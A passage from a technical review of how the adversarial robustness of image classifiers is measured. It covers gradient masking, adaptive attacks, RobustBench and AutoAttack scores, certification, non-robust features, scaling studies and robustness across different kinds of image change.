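MID seems to have made the network more fragile, though a tester who ran only Square Attack would conclude that it had raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 88.8%. At a budget of 0.0025, or 0.64 of a pixel level, the four attacks together left the undefended network with 12.2% robust accuracy and the network with MID with 0.6%.

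Square Attack probably failed because the MID network is randomised. When gradient-free attacks fail, the model is most often a randomised one, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. Another MID network, trained on the CelebA face dataset, behaved like a randomised model. At a budget of 0.00001, about 0.003 of a level, each attack alone left it with 72% to 73% accuracy, but the four together left 57.4%. A classifier that sometimes makes random mistakes would produce this pattern, because each extra attack gives it more chances to make one.

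NegLS misled the cross-entropy attack instead. It trains the network to be overconfident, which shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy. Here are its results as the budget grew (robust accuracy in %):

| Budget | In levels | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 82.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.0025 | 0.64 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.031 | 7.9 | 78.2 | 0 |

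The budget grew twelvefold between the last two rows, but the cross-entropy attack found errors in only about two more images. On a ResNet-18 with the same defence, accuracy under this attack even rose, from 81.4% to 81.5%. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

A tester who understands how a defence works can design an attack for it, called an adaptive attack. By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive testing. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from recent conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only well-known tools. They found that many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and Tramèr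 and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture can change which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps as the pixels change. For an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the developers reported 50.0% accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40 and saw the loss fluctuate so much that the attack seemed to find errors by chance.

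The next attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. Averaging smooths out the jumps and shows which direction raises the loss over a wider area. After 100 steps, which take 2 million backward passes per image, accuracy was 0.16%. The network was therefore much less robust than it would have been with adversarial training alone.

RobustBench lists a different k-winners-take-all network, by Xiao and colleagues, whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. One run of Auto-PGD and 30 runs of Square Attack then lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack already includes both attacks, so running them more times was enough to find the additional errors.

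Small overestimates matter too, because they can make a harmful addition look useful. In April 2026, RobustBench listed three networks that their developers had made by adding a component to an existing robust network. The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in %:

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
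| MeanSparse, on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All three additions appear to improve robustness under AutoAttack but reduce it under stronger attacks. MeanSparse replaces values close to their average with the average, so the gradient there is zero. Auto-PGD with BPDA works around the zero gradient and lowers the network's accuracy to 73.10%. The network ranks first under AutoAttack, but this result puts it below the same network without MeanSparse. For the Neural ODE network, the extra attack generated adversarial examples on the original network and tested them on the modified one.

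Croce and colleagues nevertheless defend a fixed set of attacks, because adaptive tests are time-consuming and differ from one defence to the next. They argue that a fixed set is accurate in most cases if the benchmark restricts which networks it accepts. RobustBench therefore accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and contain no optimisation loop. Its maintainers also welcome adaptive tests from outside, and say on its website that they are interested in the best known robust accuracy of each network.

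The leaderboard gives this approach some support. The AutoAttack score exceeds the best known accuracy by more than 0.2 points for only five of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries. Four of those have an unusual component, and the fifth mixes the outputs of two networks. But for many of the other entries, the two numbers may match only because nobody has tried a better attack. An unusual layer is a good reason to try attacks beyond AutoAttack, even when the AutoAttack score looks plausible.

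### A checklist for weak attacks

Most of these checks come from Athalye and colleagues and from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They cost little compared with designing a new attack.

| Check | Result to expect | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget in stages | Accuracy never rises, and eventually reaches zero | The search is stuck, or the code has a bug |
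| Compare one step with many | Many steps find more errors | The steps are too large, or the slopes mislead |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy hardly changes | The search stopped too early |
| Compare white-box with black-box attacks | White-box attacks find more errors | Gradient masking |
| Try adversarial examples from a similar network | They cause fewer errors than the white-box attack | Gradient masking |
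| Add random noise of the same size | It finds no errors that the attack missed | Gradient masking, or a weak search |
| Fix all random choices | The attack succeeds more often | The attack fails for a reason other than randomness |
| Remove the defence | Accuracy collapses | The attack doesn't work even on an ordinary network |

The budget check should include budgets much larger than the one reported. At 128 levels, accuracy should be no better than guessing, because every picture can be turned the same grey. On CIFAR-10, changes of 51 levels already make most pictures unrecognisable. If accuracy is still well above zero at such budgets, the attack is failing, and its results at 4 or 8 levels are also suspect.

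More attack steps should never raise accuracy, provided that the tester records every error found along the way and not just the final image. According to the guide, white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. By the guide's logic, there is little reason to accept a score that depends on stopping at 100 steps, because a real attacker can run 1,000.

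For the noise check, the guide suggests trying at least 10,000 random changes per image, because a few would reveal little. A randomised network also needs a control without any attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested one that mislabelled the same unaltered image on 5% to 10% of runs, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the original image repeatedly. Requiring 10 errors in 10 runs, as Athalye and colleagues did, keeps these random errors from counting as successful attacks.

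Comparing attacks image by image is more informative than comparing their averages. As with restarts, an image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. For the MID network on FaceScrub, the best single attack left about nine images correctly classified, but no image was classified correctly under all four attacks. Image-by-image results also show where a black-box attack succeeded and a white-box attack failed, and those images are the best place to look for the cause of masking.

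Failing one of these checks strongly suggests a problem, but a defence that passes them all has only weak evidence of robustness. The guide describes its list as neither necessary nor sufficient, and notes that some of the strongest defences do not meet every item. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who had begun to treat five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test. They argue that some defences mask gradients without showing those signs. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case.

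### Ranking the attacks themselves

A tester can also check how well an attack performs on networks where many others have been tried. *AttackBench* (2024) compares 102 implementations of gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image to find the smallest change that causes an error. For each image, the benchmark keeps the smallest change found by any attack, and together these changes give the robustness curve of a hypothetical best attack.

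The benchmark's measure, optimality, depends on how close an attack's curve comes to that best curve. With A for the area under a curve up to a chosen budget, it amounts to

optimality = (A_none − A_attack) / (A_none − A_best),

where A_none belongs to an attack that never succeeds. Take the five images from the section on budgets, whose smallest harmful changes were 0, 1, 3, 3 and 9 levels. Up to 9 levels, the area under the best curve is their average, 3.2. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at 80% throughout, which gives an area of 7.2. If another attack needs 0, 1, 4 and 6 levels for the first four images and fails on the fifth, its area is 4.0. Its optimality is (7.2 − 4.0) / (7.2 − 3.2), or 80%.

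Averaging over networks gives the final ranking. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, see this as an advantage over success rates at a single budget, since an attack can do well at one budget and badly at another. These are some of the L-infinity results from *AttackBench* (optimality in %):

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 | 99.2 |
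| Auto-PGD, untargeted | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack | 90.8 | 98.2 |
| Auto-PGD, as coded in the ART library | 77.5 | – |
| Fast gradient sign method | 62.9 | – |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack, as coded in the Foolbox library | 32.0 | – |

Two programs with the same name can differ more than two different attacks. The ImageNet score of 97.0% for untargeted Auto-PGD comes from a library called AdvLib, while the original code scored 39.1%. The original used a cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that the loss often matters more than the step size. ART's version starts from five random points instead of one, so it uses up its passes before it has tried smaller budgets. (Cinà and colleagues quote a larger drop for ART, from 90.9% to 26%, but that result is for L1 budgets, which limit the sum of all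 the changes.)

Foolbox's version of Brendel and Bethge's attack, which is at the bottom of the table, also fails the simplest check on the list. Any working attack should fool a network on 100% of images when the size of the change is unlimited, but this one fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on only 42.9%. A tester could have spotted the problem without comparing the attack with the other 101 implementations.

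Optimality measures an attack's efficiency as well as its strength. ART's five starting points lower its score under a fixed limit on passes, but they could help a tester with more computing time. The best curve also shows only the best results that these attacks achieved. The benchmark leaves out gradient-free attacks, so on a network with masked gradients every attack in the pool may miss the same errors, and one of them could still score close to 100%. No attack averaged 100% across the networks, which is a reason to combine several, as AutoAttack does.

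### Proving that no error exists

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, using a proof that covers every allowed change at once. One calculation was enough for the four-pixel classifier. In a deep network, the calculation has to pass through many layers, and computing an exact answer quickly becomes impractical.

A method that needs less computation tracks the range of each value through the network. Suppose one pixel may change by d, anywhere from −2 to +2 levels, and two units in the network each output 5 + d. The final score is the first unit minus the second, plus 1. The changes cancel, so the score is always 1 and the label never changes. But the method tracks each unit's range separately, as 3 to 7, so it computes the lowest possible score as 3 − 7 + 1 = −3 and cannot certify the image. It could certify the image only at budgets below half a level.

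Such a method can fail to certify a robust image, but it can never certify one that has an error within the budget. The true value therefore lies between the two bounds:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

The gap between the bounds depends largely on the network. Developers can train a network so that the ranges stay narrow, which makes proofs easier. RobustBench includes a five-layer network from 2020 that was trained this way. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its clean accuracy is 44.73%, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and proofs guarantee 32.24%. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images are undecided, meaning that AutoAttack found no error but the proofs didn't rule one out. Even a perfect attack could therefore lower the AutoAttack score by no more than 0.4 points.

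That certainty comes with much lower accuracy. The verifiable network is about as accurate on unaltered pictures as Mądry and colleagues' network is under AutoAttack (44.04%). More generally, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* said in 2019 that proofs are better evidence than attacks, but that they often require a network designed for them, and that the best defences without proofs appeared far more robust.

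A proof also applies only to the images it was run on. The 3,224 certified test images will keep their labels under any change of up to 8 levels, but a new photograph needs its own proof, and the attempt may fail.

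## What the test shows that clean accuracy hides

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of April 2026, two networks have nearly the same clean accuracy, 93.79% and 93.68%. Under attack at 8/255, the first has a robust accuracy of 0.26% and the second 73.71%. The first network comes from a paper that proposed a way to make networks robust. The standardly trained network from the first section is also on the leaderboard, with a higher clean accuracy than either, 94.78%, and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

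Clean accuracy is a better guide among networks that have all had similar adversarial training. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four such ImageNet networks with human viewers, and list their scores on 1,000 validation images at 4/255 (in %):

| Network | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Correct labels lost to AutoAttack |
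|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 41 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 33 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 24 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 22 |

The four models rank in the same order before and after the attack, but clean accuracy understates the differences between them. ResNet-101 trails Swin-L by 8.7 points on ordinary images and by 20.1 under AutoAttack. We can't tell from the table which design is best, because ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule than the other three.

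In May 2026, another Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR, led the ImageNet table that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, with 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. The Swin-L in the table above, which dates from February 2023, was second with 59.56%, a difference of 6 images out of 5,000. Its score there is lower than 62.3% probably because the test images differ, since a sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

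Two models on the same list have nearly equal clean accuracy but very different robust accuracy. A standardly trained ResNet-50 scores 76.52% clean and 0.00% robust, while a MIMIR network, Swin-B, scores 76.62% and 55.90%. Even among models of the same design, the one with higher clean accuracy can be less robust. A third Swin-L has higher clean accuracy than the leader, at 79.36%, but its robust accuracy is almost 6 points lower.

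### How far away the nearest error is

The gap between clean and robust accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for a change within the budget to cause an error. For the two CIFAR-10 networks above, the gap is 93.53% and 19.97% of images, respectively.

The four-pixel classifier from the first section has a score of +0.30, which the worst change reduces to zero at about 2.1 levels. Suppose a second classifier has weights one tenth as large and a bias of −0.40 instead of −6.70. Its score for the same picture is also +0.30, so it gives the same label with the same confidence. But each level of the worst change lowers its score by only 0.014, so it takes about 21 levels to cause an error.

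Confidence on ordinary images can be a misleading guide to robustness. Salvatore and colleagues report that standard CIFAR-10 networks often give their predicted label a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks give only 60% to 70% on test images they label correctly. Someone who assumed that higher confidence meant a more distant decision boundary would therefore choose the less robust network.

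### Patterns that people do not use

One explanation for such close boundaries is that ordinary pictures contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these useful, non-robust features. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

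E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Suppose a feature's average agreement with the label, E[y · f(x)], is 0.4. If an attack within the budget can push the feature 0.1 in the wrong direction, the agreement is still 0.3, and the feature is robust. If the attack can push it by 0.6, the agreement becomes −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. Nothing in ordinary training favors the robust feature, because both kinds reduce the loss on unaltered images.

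To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled.

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and make a small change that causes the network to predict it.
3. Replace the image's label with the target. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

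A network that learned only what people see should fail this test. These are the accuracies on ordinary test images (in %, 2019):

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | A reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, target chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, target fixed for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row reports the stricter test. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on a dog's visible shape will label real dogs as cats. An accuracy of 43.7% means that the network learned the faint pattern instead, even though the visible shape also predicted the training labels. With random targets, a little information about the new label can leak into visible features, and follow-up work found that this leak explains a small part of the accuracy in that setting.

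In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated picture until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer as the training image did. The new pictures therefore kept mainly the features that the adversarially trained network used. Standard training on these pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When the researchers built the pictures with a standard network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. So vulnerability depends on the training data as well as the training method.

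This account also explains why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

Non-robust features cannot be the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples, built by Nakkiran, that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's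 nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that they deserve the name "features", because a network should be able to learn good general representations from real features alone. These objections concern how much the account explains and leave the relabelling result intact.

Mouton and colleagues repeated that experiment on their five sets of medical images, using 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 and random targets. A network trained only on the relabelled pictures reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. (These figures are averages of per-class accuracy, so common and rare classes count equally.) Accuracy was well above chance on all five sets at both 4/255 and 8/255. A hospital that checked only clean accuracy would not know how much of a network's success came from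 patterns that no radiologist can see.

### Class regions that nearly fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues think non-robust features leave something out, because robust networks do more than ignore a few patterns. Their class regions, the sets of images that they confidently assign to one class, shrink in almost every direction. To sample a region, the researchers start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability of the class passes 0.9. They then estimate how many directions the samples spread across:

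dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one direction. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in all others, the formula gives 3.

| Network | Directions available | Natural pictures of one class | The network's class region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
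| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

For CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, the researchers set a minimum score of 0.6, about twice what real photographs get for simple descriptions. The region of images that met this minimum was as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, they call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment".

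Almost all the sampled images look like noise. The exceptions come from the smallest regions of the most robust networks. Sampling from regions of 80 to 140 dimensions in one network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had regions of about 1,400 dimensions or more, and its samples looked like noise.

The sampling method probably accounts for part of the correlation between dimension and robustness. Random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions. If small changes are enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and the estimated dimension is close to 3,072. The estimate is then partly another measure of how easily small changes alter the output, so it is weaker evidence that dimension affects robustness.

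The simplified model with ellipsoids reproduces the trend but not the size of the effect. In the simulation, the squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's dimension rises to 3,072. Moving every value by 8 levels gives a squared length of only 3,072 × (8/255)² = 3.0, so an 8-level attack would fall far short of the region. In real standard networks, the region is much closer than that, so something besides dimension must matter.

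### Does more data or a larger network help?

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. By their formula, the success rate falls from roughly 36% with the smallest dataset to 23% with the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger. Even this drop may be partly due to model size, because the larger models also tended to have more data.

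We can infer almost nothing about L-infinity robustness from those numbers. The attacks included coloured geometric masks, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the objects. They had no limit on the size of the change and did not use the models' gradients. A model can classify images well despite a visible mask and still misclassify them when each colour value changes by one level.

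CLIP shows how large that difference can be. It learned from a vast collection of pictures and captions gathered from the web, and it can classify ImageNet photographs without training on them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, attacked it and several defended versions with 10 steps of PGD at 1/255. These are some of their ImageNet results (in %):

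| Version | What the defence changes | Clean | Robust at 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 59.69 | 1.15 |
| TeCoA | The image network's weights | 34.89 | 18.89 |
| FARE | The image network's weights | 48.79 | 14.00 |
| FAP | Added inputs, called prompts | 55.15 | 22.33 |
| SCC | Processing at test time | 56.03 | 49.77 |
| CLBP, the paper's own | Prompts and processing at test time | 65.96 | 58.42 |

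Plain CLIP loses nearly all its accuracy when pixel values can change by just one level, the smallest change an image file can store, and its true robust accuracy can't be higher at 2 or 4 levels. Retraining the image network helps, but TeCoA's clean accuracy falls by 25 points while its robust accuracy rises by 18. The retrained versions had only five rounds of training against a two-step attack, so they don't show how robust adversarial training could make CLIP.

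The last two rows need more caution. Both methods combine predictions from 32 altered copies of each picture. CLBP draws its copies at random, and ten steps of PGD are a short search against a randomised system. CLBP's training on ImageNet also partly explains its lead over SCC on clean images.

### A projected ceiling of 90%

Scale has done more when it is combined with adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far it could go on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has too few pictures for the purpose, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more. They rated each generator's output by FID, a score that is lower when generated pictures resemble real ones more closely. They then trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on datasets of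 different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is a mixture of clean and adversarial loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains when both are infinite. In the full formula, B and E also depend on image quality.

According to the fit, N and D should grow at about the same rate when the pictures are good. By that measure, the best earlier network had too many parameters for its data. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. With more computation and 300 million synthetic pictures, they reached 73.71%, the leading score given at the start of this section.

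The same formula predicts that further gains will be slow and will stop near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching their estimate of human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, which they put at about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their best network took a little over 10^21, so the projection extends roughly a billion times beyond the largest run, too far for the exact figure to mean much. The fit also covers only one family of networks, WideResNets, and a better training method would change its constants.

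To find out what the remaining 10% consists of, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 images that the best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The three people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy is 90.46%, close to the projected ceiling. GPT-4's overall accuracy is 85.31%. The human figure is an upper bound for this set of images. It is not the robust accuracy of people, because the attack targeted the network, and one that targeted human vision might cause more mistakes.

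An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like a different animal or vehicle. The others showed nothing clear. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%.

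This is the most direct evidence that a budget of 8 levels can change the correct answer on CIFAR-10, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. But only three colleagues checked the images, and some of the pictures were hard to begin with. The network had mislabelled about 630 of the 2,629 without any attack. The corrected benchmark's list of invalid images also depends on the network under attack, because AutoAttack would change the images differently for another network. Anyone who uses the benchmark for a new model should have people check that model's own adversarial images.

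In April 2026, the 73.71% network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, which had no entry dated after 2024. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the leader dated from 2023 and had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. This standstill fits the prediction of slow gains, but it could also be because researchers were submitting fewer networks.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet rose a great deal before it too levelled off. A ResNet-50 from 2019 scores 29.22% at 4/255 in Croce and colleagues' table, about half of what the Swin-L networks reach. Larger networks were one reason, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that small changes in design and training also had a large effect, above all replacing the layer that cuts a picture into squares with one that slides small filters over it.

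### The price in clean accuracy

A paper on a robust network usually gives its clean and robust accuracy, but seldom says how accurate the same design would be with standard training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked out this difference for 186 networks from RobustBench. The averages for the three L-infinity lists are as follows (July 2026):

| List | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Compared with the same or a similar design | Compared with the best standard network |
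|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points | −12.01 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −17.47 points | −29.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −8.52 points | −17.88 points |

Comparing networks of the same design is more useful than comparing against the best standard network, which may also be larger or have seen more data. The design comparison is still approximate on the CIFAR lists, because Bunzel found published results for the exact design of only 41 of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks and 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 networks, and used a related design for most of the rest. For the exact matches alone, the average loss is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100.

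These averages include many old methods. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, which is 5.85 points below the best standard network's 99.50%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points less accurate than the standard network on RobustBench, but that comparison understates the loss because their network is larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. It makes more than 12 times as many mistakes on ordinary images as the best standard network.

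Robust training may lower accuracy on ordinary pictures because it makes a network give up non-robust features, fragile patterns that can help classify those pictures. Ilyas and colleagues derive this effect exactly for two classes that follow bell curves in many dimensions. The most accurate classifier relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little. Robust training, here against L2 changes, finds the correct class centres but overestimates the variances, especially the small ones. For one setting of their formula, true variances of 0.01 and 4 become about 1.1 and 5.8. If the class centres are equally far apart in both directions, the narrow direction's weight falls from 400 times that of the wide one to about 5 times. The resulting classifier resists small changes better but makes more mistakes on unaltered data.

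But Ilyas and colleagues also describe a very similar case in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and standard training still finds a fragile one. More generally, if no two pictures with different correct labels lie within 2n levels of each other, there must be a classifier that is right about everything within n levels of every picture. In that case, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from the difficulty of finding that classifier with the available data and methods, and better methods could reduce it.

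The record on CIFAR-10 supports this view up to a point. The network of Mądry and colleagues from 2017 scores 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust, and the 2024 leader is better on both counts. Researchers have also combined a standard network with a robust one and mixed their outputs. RobustBench lists several of these mixtures (in %, April and May 2026):

| List | Leading single network, clean / robust | Mixture, clean / robust |
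|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62 / 59.68 | 81.48 / 58.50 |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gains almost 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than 1 point of robustness. Much of the accuracy loss on that list therefore came from using one network to be both accurate and robust. The mixtures are still less accurate than the best standard networks on ordinary images, and they have to run two networks for every image. Of the 184 robust networks that Bunzel could match to a standard design, only two were more accurate than their match, each by 0.4 points or less.

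Whether the price is worth paying also depends on the pictures a classifier will meet. Mouton and colleagues tested their medical networks on ordinary images, on images with blur, noise and other artificial faults, and under AutoAttack at 4/255 (accuracy averaged over classes, in %):

| | Tissue slides, standard | Tissue slides, adversarial training | Retina scans, standard | Retina scans, adversarial training |
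|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 88.55 | 76.08 | 82.90 | 72.60 |
| Artificial faults | 24.89 | 45.78 | 27.72 | 60.90 |
| AutoAttack | 0 | 57.45 | 0 | 59.00 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points on clean images and raised it by 21 to 33 points on faulty images that involved no attack. There was no such gain on the chest X-rays. The standard networks had no special training for blur or noise either, and adding it might have narrowed the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

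## What a good score does not show

A score at 4/255 covers only changes that move each colour value by at most 4 levels. Many harmless changes exceed that limit. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 20, 20, 200, 200 and the picture shifts one pixel to the right, the row becomes 20, 20, 20, 200. One value has changed by 180 levels, but the picture still shows the same thing.

### Robustness to one kind of change but not another

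The 2019 study *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* measured how well resistance to one kind of change carries over to others, using ResNet-50 networks and 100 ImageNet classes. The five kinds were L-infinity, L2, L1 (which limits the sum of all the pixel changes), JPEG (which limits how far the strengths of JPEG's patterns change), and elastic deformations (which move neighbouring pixels together over short distances). The researchers trained networks against each kind at several sizes, then attacked the networks with all five kinds at six or seven sizes each, for a total of 32 attacks.

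Training against large elastic deformations made networks more resistant to those deformations but less accurate under every other kind of attack. L2 training was a better general choice than L-infinity training, with slightly lower accuracy under L-infinity attacks but higher accuracy under the rest. Such comparisons need to test every kind of change at a range of sizes, because a deliberately skewed choice of sizes could make the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were.

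Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, give exact figures for rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. Their spatial attack tried 300 combinations of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels, and kept the worst. The L-infinity budget was 0.031, or 7.9 levels. The combined attack rotated and shifted the picture first, then added the L-infinity change (accuracy in %):

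| Training | Clean | L-infinity | Rotation and shift | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.68 | 0.00 | 25.94 | 0.00 |
| L-infinity | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 | 3.52 |
| Rotation and shift | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 | 0.00 |
| Alternating between all three attacks | 83.65 | 49.45 | 76.01 | 35.33 |

The network with L-infinity training was more vulnerable to rotations and shifts than the standard one. Its accuracy fell to almost zero when the picture was turned slightly before the usual attack, which a reader could not tell from its score of 53.01%. But the last row suggests that much of this weakness comes from the attacks left out of the training. Adding the other two attacks lowered L-infinity robustness by less than 4 points and raised robustness to rotations and shifts by more than 57 points.

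Results for other norms are less one-sided. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an L1 budget of 4 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 1,020 levels in total. An attack can spread that budget over all 3,072 colour values, changing each by about a third of a level, or concentrate it on four values, changing each from 0 to 255. An L1 version of Auto-PGD fooled a standard ResNet-18 on 96% of the images it had labelled correctly, a network trained against L-infinity attacks on 28.5%, and one trained against L1 attacks on 8.65%. The networks have different designs, which may explain part of the gap, but L-infinity training evidently gave considerable protection against L1 attacks, even though it never included them.

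The L-infinity network was still vulnerable to large changes to a few values. When Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to each value at 32 levels or less, attacks on standard networks kept at least 95% of their success. On the L-infinity network, Auto-PGD lost more than 5% of its success even with a cap of 64 levels.

*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports that a ConvNeXt-T network trained at 4/255 scored 46.2% on ImageNet against L-infinity changes, but only 30.6% and 9.2% against changes limited by two other norms. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) tested leading networks under several norms and found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness.

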